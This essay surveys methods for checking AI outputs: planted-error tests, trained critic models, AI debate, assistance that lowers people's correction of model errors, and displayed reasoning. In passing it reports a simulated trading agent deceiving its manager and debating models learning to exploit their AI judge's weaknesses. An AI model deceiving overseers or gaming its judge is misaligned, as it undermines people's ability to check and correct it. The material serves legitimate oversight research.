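An organisation can measure how many errors reviewers miss by planting some itself. It takes outputs that specialists have verified, inserts faults into some, and mixes them all into the normal queue. It records which faults each reviewer catches, then removes all the planted material before anyone can use it. Airports do this with *threat image projection*, in which software adds the image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener learns straight afterwards whether she caught it, so the method also trains her. Planted errors also counter people's tendency to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

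Annotation projects use similar tests. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words. Their example changes "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" to "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". Annotators who used the simpler form of error marking highlighted 56% of the damaged parts, compared with 76% for those who used the full form.

These figures understate how often people noticed the damage. Annotators who used the simpler form gave the undamaged version a higher score 86% of the time, so some had evidently lowered the score without highlighting the nonsense. The result of a planted test therefore depends on what counts as catching the error. An unexplained low score may be enough if the scores are only used to compare systems, but not if the reviewer's job is to block wrong outputs.

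Riley and colleagues tested whether reviewers question a warning. They added error marks to parts of translations where none of three earlier annotators had found a problem, then asked professional translators to correct the marks. Planted errors would not measure this, because they test whether a reviewer finds a fault without a warning. On average, translators left 13% of the false marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German. One English-to-German translator left 79%, while the median for that language pair was 13.5%. A manager who saw only the average would not know that one person was accepting most of the marks.

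#### Estimating a catch rate

Suppose a company plants 40 errors over a month and a reviewer catches 30. Her estimated catch rate is 75%, but a different set of 40 might have given a different result. For *n* planted errors and an observed catch rate *p*, an approximate 95% range, known as the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Errors caught | Observed catch rate | 95% range |
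|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 30 of 40 | 75% | 60% to 86% |
| 120 of 160 | 75% | 68% to 81% |

A reviewer who catches all 20 planted errors could still be missing about one in six errors overall. Halving the uncertainty range takes roughly four times as many planted errors, so a small team may learn more by pooling its reviewers' results. But a pooled figure can hide someone like the translator who left 79% of the false marks. The formula also assumes that catches are independent, so 40 copies of the same fault would provide much less information than 40 different ones.

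The catch rate helps estimate how many real errors got through. If the reviewer also found 90 real errors that month, a 75% catch rate implies there were about 120 in total and she missed about 30. With the range of 60% to 86%, the number missed could be from about 15 to 60.

This calculation depends on real errors being as easy to find as planted ones, and they are often harder to find. The person who plants an error has to think of it, so the planted set leaves out errors nobody expects. An inserted sentence may also differ in style from the text around it, which makes it easier to spot. Filters and tests have usually removed the obvious real errors before a reviewer sees the output. If the reviewer catches 75% of planted errors but only 50% of real ones, her 90 catches mean she missed 90 real errors, not 30.

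A company can make planted errors more realistic by reusing mistakes that the same system made in earlier work, though this leaves out the best-hidden mistakes because nobody has found them. Some faults are also much harder to catch than others, as in the coding experiment, so a company could get almost any catch rate by choosing which faults to plant. It should keep the mix of faults constant when comparing months, and report results separately for each type, such as wrong numbers, missing warnings and misused sources.

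The planted set also needs correct outputs, so that the company can count false alarms as well as caught errors. If each review takes five minutes, a set of 40 planted errors and 40 correct outputs adds nearly seven hours of work a month.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. Kocmi and colleagues showed annotators the original and damaged versions of a document within the same batch of 100 passages, so an attentive annotator could have noticed the repetition. If reviewers look only for the kinds of fault their employer usually plants, those faults become a new proxy, and the measured catch rate rises while real errors still get through. To detect this, the employer can have specialists thoroughly recheck a random sample of approved outputs and compare the number of errors they find with the number the planted tests predict.

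## AI help for reviewers: critics, debate and shared work

Planted errors show how much a reviewer misses, but they don't help her find the real errors she overlooks. An AI assistant might help by pointing to the sentence, line of code or step most likely to be wrong. The hope is that confirming a fault is usually easier than finding it. A reviewer may need an hour to read a program for mistakes but only a minute to test one suspicious line. An assistant that picks out the right line reduces the work of checking and leaves the decision to her.

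Reviewers may come to use the assistant's opinion as another proxy for the real claim. Suppose that 10% of outputs are wrong, and that an assistant objects to 10% of the right ones and misses 40% of the wrong ones. It is then 2.25 times as likely to stay silent on a right output as on a wrong one (0.9/0.4), so its silence lowers the chance of error from 10% to about 5%. If the assistant shares the system's misconceptions and misses 80% of the wrong outputs, the ratio falls to 1.125 and the chance of error is still about 9%, but the reviewer sees the same clean report.

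### Training a model to find faults

A *critic* is a model that takes a question and an answer and describes what is wrong with the answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained one to imitate criticisms that people had written of AI-written summaries. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that it should mention that the setting is a video game. A reviewer can confirm this by finding the game's name in the story.

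The researchers then asked people to list every fault they could find in summaries of longer texts, with or without up to eight AI-written criticisms. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to spot. People found 27% of these flaws alone and 45% with help, in about the same time per summary. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the reviewers' criticisms valid when the reviewers had help and 73% when they didn't, so reviewers don't seem to have accepted bad suggestions indiscriminately. But reviewers with help made more criticisms in total, so the number of invalid ones appears to have risen from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

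Saunders and colleagues also found that their models were better at scoring answers as flawed than at describing the flaw. A bad summary may therefore get no useful criticism even when the same model would give it a low score.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train a critic for code at OpenAI. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into AI-written programs and described each one. They were supposed to pick bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. They then rated several AI-written criticisms of each program, partly by whether these mentioned the inserted bug. The researchers trained the reward model on the contractors' overall ratings.

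The inserted bugs gave the raters a known fault to look for. Without a known fault, a rater has to decide whether an obscure technical complaint is right, and may reward the complaint that sounds most expert. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

One of the critic's comments was about a function that should open files only in the folder "/safedir". The code checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir", and the critic pointed out that a similarly named folder would also pass. A reviewer can test this in seconds with a path such as "/safedir2/notes.txt".

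The critic caught substantially more inserted bugs than the contractors did, although they had a median of five years' experience with Python and took around 50 minutes per program. The researchers think the contractors mainly lost out because they made fewer comments. Making more comments has a cost, because critics that list more problems also invent more. To control this, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate criticisms per program and kept the one with the highest value of

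r + λk,

where r is the reward model's score, k is the number of passages the criticism objects to, and λ sets how much extra objections count. A higher λ catches more bugs and produces more false alarms. The researchers did not know which balance would help raters most. Contractors who started from the critic's comments wrote reviews about as thorough as the critic's own, with fewer invented problems, but they still reported more invented problems than contractors working alone.

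The researchers also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, reviewers who saw its criticism substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Without criticisms, second raters only gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the answers first rated flawless. At those rates, a reviewer would look at about four answers to find a bad one, instead of about 17. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, since the 24% covers only answers it had objected to, and some reviewers may have lowered a rating because of a plausible but false complaint.

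False alarms remain a problem for newer models. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether a simulated trading agent had deceived its manager. Sonnet wrongly flagged 31 honest reports that groups of three people classified correctly, while the groups wrongly flagged only two that Sonnet got right. Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that people missed. It was used as a general judge without training as a critic, so the result doesn't show how a trained critic would do.

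### Debate

A reviewer may not be able to tell whether a criticism is right. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds a second model whose task is to attack what the first one claims. The two models are equally capable, and each defends a different answer to a question. In a typical round, both write an argument without seeing the other's latest one, and a judge reads the arguments. The debaters respond to each other in the next round, and the judge picks an answer at the end. If developers trained models to win such debates, a false claim would help a debater only when the opponent couldn't refute it convincingly. The method therefore depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie.

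Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single advisor argues for one answer and the judge can question the advisor. The advisor argues for the right answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would be right 50% of the time.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Most of the debaters were students with experience of competitive debating. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar stories with AI debaters. More recent experiments used real-world claims. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues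 (2026) tested claims about little-known science and technology. Where the table gives two figures, the first is the judges' accuracy before they read any arguments.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges' accuracy with one advisor | Judges' accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | AI | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | 78% | 88% |
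| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | AI | 61.4%, then 60.0% | 63.2%, then 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | AI | 51.3%, then 48.8% | 41.3%, then 57.6% |

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, so both forms of help were useful.

Debate made no difference with the AI debaters of 2023, partly because they were bad at arguing convincingly for wrong answers. Judges answered wrongly 13% of the time when an AI advisor argued for the wrong answer, compared with 40% when a human advisor did. When the AI advisor argued for the right answer, judges were wrong 26% of the time.

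Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as a judge and found that its accuracy fell as single advisors became more persuasive but rose as debaters did. This fits the earlier experiments, in which nobody argued against the model and training made its wrong arguments harder for people to reject.

Judges in these story debates had an easy check that helped them identify the right answer. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text exactly. Judges could therefore compare a few genuine passages without reading the whole story. In Michael and colleagues' debates between humans, judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

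Judges still made avoidable mistakes. Michael and colleagues examined the roughly 25 human debates that ended in a wrong verdict and often found more than one cause. In 46%, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before either side could reply. Proxies such as a debater's superficial behaviour (13%) or rhetoric and style (8%) were less common causes.

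The COVID-19 experiment suggests that a single advisor can make judges less accurate. Among judges with mainstream prior beliefs, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with one advisor and rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate.

Carro and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the 507 participants knew little about the topics and the debaters had no hidden source to quote from. About half the participants began with a false general belief. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will tend to believe that American policy in the 1970s concerned only research into them. Each participant who judged a debate read only one.

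The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but they started below chance, so tossing a coin would have raised it to about 50%. The percentages imply 92 judges, which gives the final figure a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it isn't clearly better than chance. The final nine-point gap between debate and the single advisor could be random variation. Debate seems to have corrected some false beliefs without making the judges reliable.

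Combining judges' votes may help more. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing a debate after reading it did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Carro and colleagues review other research that also suggests access to evidence matters. When debaters have no information that the judge lacks, debate hasn't consistently beaten letting the judge answer alone. In one experiment that trained models through debate, the debaters learned to exploit weaknesses in their AI judge.

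### Help that hides lost corrections

Many assistants only suggest an answer, without a critic or an opponent. In an October 2026 study, Shi and colleagues tested how such help changes which errors people catch. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items in eight data sets. Raters decided, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or which film director fitted a set of clues. Three raters judged each item in each condition, and the researchers took the most common answer as the group's verdict.

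One group of raters had no help. Others saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in random order, each with a short reason, but couldn't see how confident the model was. In the third condition, Gemini 3 Flash split the item into smaller questions. It filled in an answer when its repeated attempts agreed and left the other questions to the rater, who then reviewed the combined result.

The researchers measured two kinds of accuracy. The first, q₁, is the share of items people get right among those the model gets right when it answers alone. The second, q₀, is the share people get right among those the model gets wrong. If the model is right on a share *a* of all items, then

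overall human accuracy = a·q₁ + (1 − a)·q₀.

An organisation that already has the model's answers gains little from a high q₁. It needs a high q₀, because a person can correct the model only in the cases q₀ covers.

| Condition | Model used for comparison | Accuracy when the model is right (q₁) | Accuracy when the model is wrong (q₀) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | Sonnet | 76.2% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
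| Candidate answers | Sonnet | 83.5% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| No help | Gemini | 77.6% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Smaller questions | Gemini | 89.1% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items, so the overall figures for the first two rows are

0.653 × 0.762 + 0.347 × 0.367 = 62.5%

and

0.653 × 0.835 + 0.347 × 0.206 = 61.7%.

Candidate answers barely changed people's overall accuracy, so a manager who tracked only that would miss that people did worse on the items Sonnet got wrong. Of every 1,000 items, Sonnet got 347 wrong, and people answered 127 of those correctly without help but only 71 with it.

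The average would be even more misleading with a better model. If q₁ and q₀ stayed the same and the model were right 90% of the time, candidate answers would raise overall human accuracy from 72% to 77%. But on the 100 items per 1,000 that the model gets wrong, people would answer only 21 correctly, compared with 37 without candidate answers. At these rates, candidate answers improve the average whenever the model is right more than about 69% of the time.

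Showing alternatives did little to make people question Sonnet's first choice. When its top-ranked answer was wrong but another of the three was right, raters who picked one of the listed answers chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception task and 16% of the time when judging which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Raters couldn't see the ranking, so they weren't choosing an answer because Sonnet had ranked it first. They may have found the reasons for the wrong answer more convincing, or made the same mistake as Sonnet.

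In one deception item, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips. It told its manager about the tips but denied having acted on them directly. The correct label was "not deceptive", because the agent's message disclosed the tips' role, and all three unaided raters chose it. Another condition showed raters candidate answers that included both verdicts. One answer argued for "deceptive" on the grounds that the agent was trying to obscure the basis for the trade. All three raters who saw the candidate answers chose "deceptive", though they were less confident than the unaided raters.

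Splitting up the task had a different weakness. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so raters mostly reviewed its work. On the film director question, one of three unaided raters correctly named Nicolas Winding Refn. Gemini's final answer was also right, but the three assisted raters didn't see it. They saw partial answers about other people, and each named a different wrong director.

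The effect varied widely between tasks. Both kinds of help improved accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups differently. Candidate answers reduced accuracy by 26 points on factual questions, where the assistant had no web search. When people checked detailed plans for a household robot, they rejected 89.7% of the unsafe ones without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with smaller questions.

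The comparison between conditions is observational, because Shi and colleagues ran them as separate studies in July and August 2026 and have no record of assigning people at random. Some of the differences may reflect who took part. But a weaker group would probably have done worse whether the model was right or wrong. Accuracy instead rose when the model was right and fell when it was wrong, as one would expect if people followed the advice. Each kind of help used a different model, so the results can't be used to determine which kind is better. The researchers also chose tasks that models often get wrong, so the overall percentages don't apply to ordinary work.

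People and models made different enough mistakes that combining their answers could have helped a great deal. Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the unaided raters would have been right on 78.0% of items, or about 72% if the raters had seen candidate answers. The researchers tried several methods for choosing between the two answers, but across 260 set-ups, even the best method for each one averaged 0.3 points below using whichever source was more accurate.

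### When displayed reasoning replaces the check

Many AI products show part or a summary of a model's *chain of thought*, the text it produces before its answer. This could help a reviewer find a bad step, but *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, November 2026), a theoretical paper, argues that it more often encourages her to defer to the model.

Lack and colleagues argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" resemble human deliberation, so the system looks like something that can weigh evidence. That alone doesn't make people defer to it, since they don't defer to every person who can think. But a user who also believes the system is more expert than she is may let its conclusion replace her own assessment. The displayed text may not describe how the model reached its answer, and another model may have shortened it. Lack and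 colleagues conclude that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons for their outputs.

The paper reports no experiment, and some of its evidence is indirect. For example, it cites a figure that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to a source, but many of the others may have had no need to check. The recommendation also seems too broad, because some explanations help. In the maze experiments, people could spot wrong answers by tracing a highlighted path, and radiologists who saw a model's step-by-step reasoning made more correct diagnoses than those without AI.

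In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (November 2026), Park, Varadarajan and colleagues show that people respond to an advisor's reasons separately from its conclusion. They measured the values of 121 people and gave them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for family. For each dilemma, one AI advisor recommended the option that the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. A second recommended the same option for other reasons. A third appealed to the person's values but recommended the other option.

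When choosing whom to ask, people picked the third advisor 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. When they considered using the advisors for new tasks, their preference shifted towards the one that matched both their values and their decision. They also became more cautious as the advisor's role grew. They chose no advisor 12% of the time for consultation and 38% of the time when the advisor would act for them.

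The dilemmas had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether reasons help people catch errors. Choosing an advisor who shares one's values but disagrees may be a good way to test one's view. But in a factual review, a reason that appeals to the reviewer's values isn't evidence that the claim is true.

Checking the reasoning also isn't always the same as checking the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of models that solve school mathematics problems, reports that 31.6% of correct answers to the hardest problems came with invalid reasoning. A bad step therefore shows that the stated argument fails, but the answer may still be right. Making the reasoning easier to read can also mislead reviewers. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites research in which highlighted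 reasoning helped people recognise correct answers but could also make incorrect ones persuasive.

An explanation helps a reviewer check a claim when it gives her a quick diagnostic test, such as tracing a path through a maze, running an input that breaks a program or looking up an exact quotation. A statement like "The evidence strongly favours option B" gives her nothing to test, however carefully the model words it.

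### What makes a pointer useful

The reviewer must be able to check a pointer quickly, even when it is a false alarm. If each check takes two minutes and one pointer in four is right, she spends eight minutes for each real fault she finds. If each check takes 20 minutes, she spends 80, and will be tempted to judge the pointers by how convincing they sound. A critic can shorten these checks by giving a failing input or the exact passage that contradicts a claim.

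The assistant also has to make different errors from the system it checks, and using another company's model may not ensure this. In Shi and colleagues' data, the correlation between Sonnet being right and Gemini being right was 0.60, while the correlation between either model being right and the unaided raters being right was 0.41. The raters were less accurate overall than either model, but in seven of the eight data sets they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did.

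Giving the assistant evidence that the first system didn't use, such as a patient's full record or new test results, may make the two systems' errors less alike. The assistant can then pass that evidence to the reviewer without giving a verdict. Shi and colleagues cite fact-checking research by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the model's conclusion. An organisation can test its assistant on outputs with known errors by comparing how many errors reviewers catch with and without it. The test should include errors that the assistant misses, since those show whether reviewers keep looking when it reports nothing.
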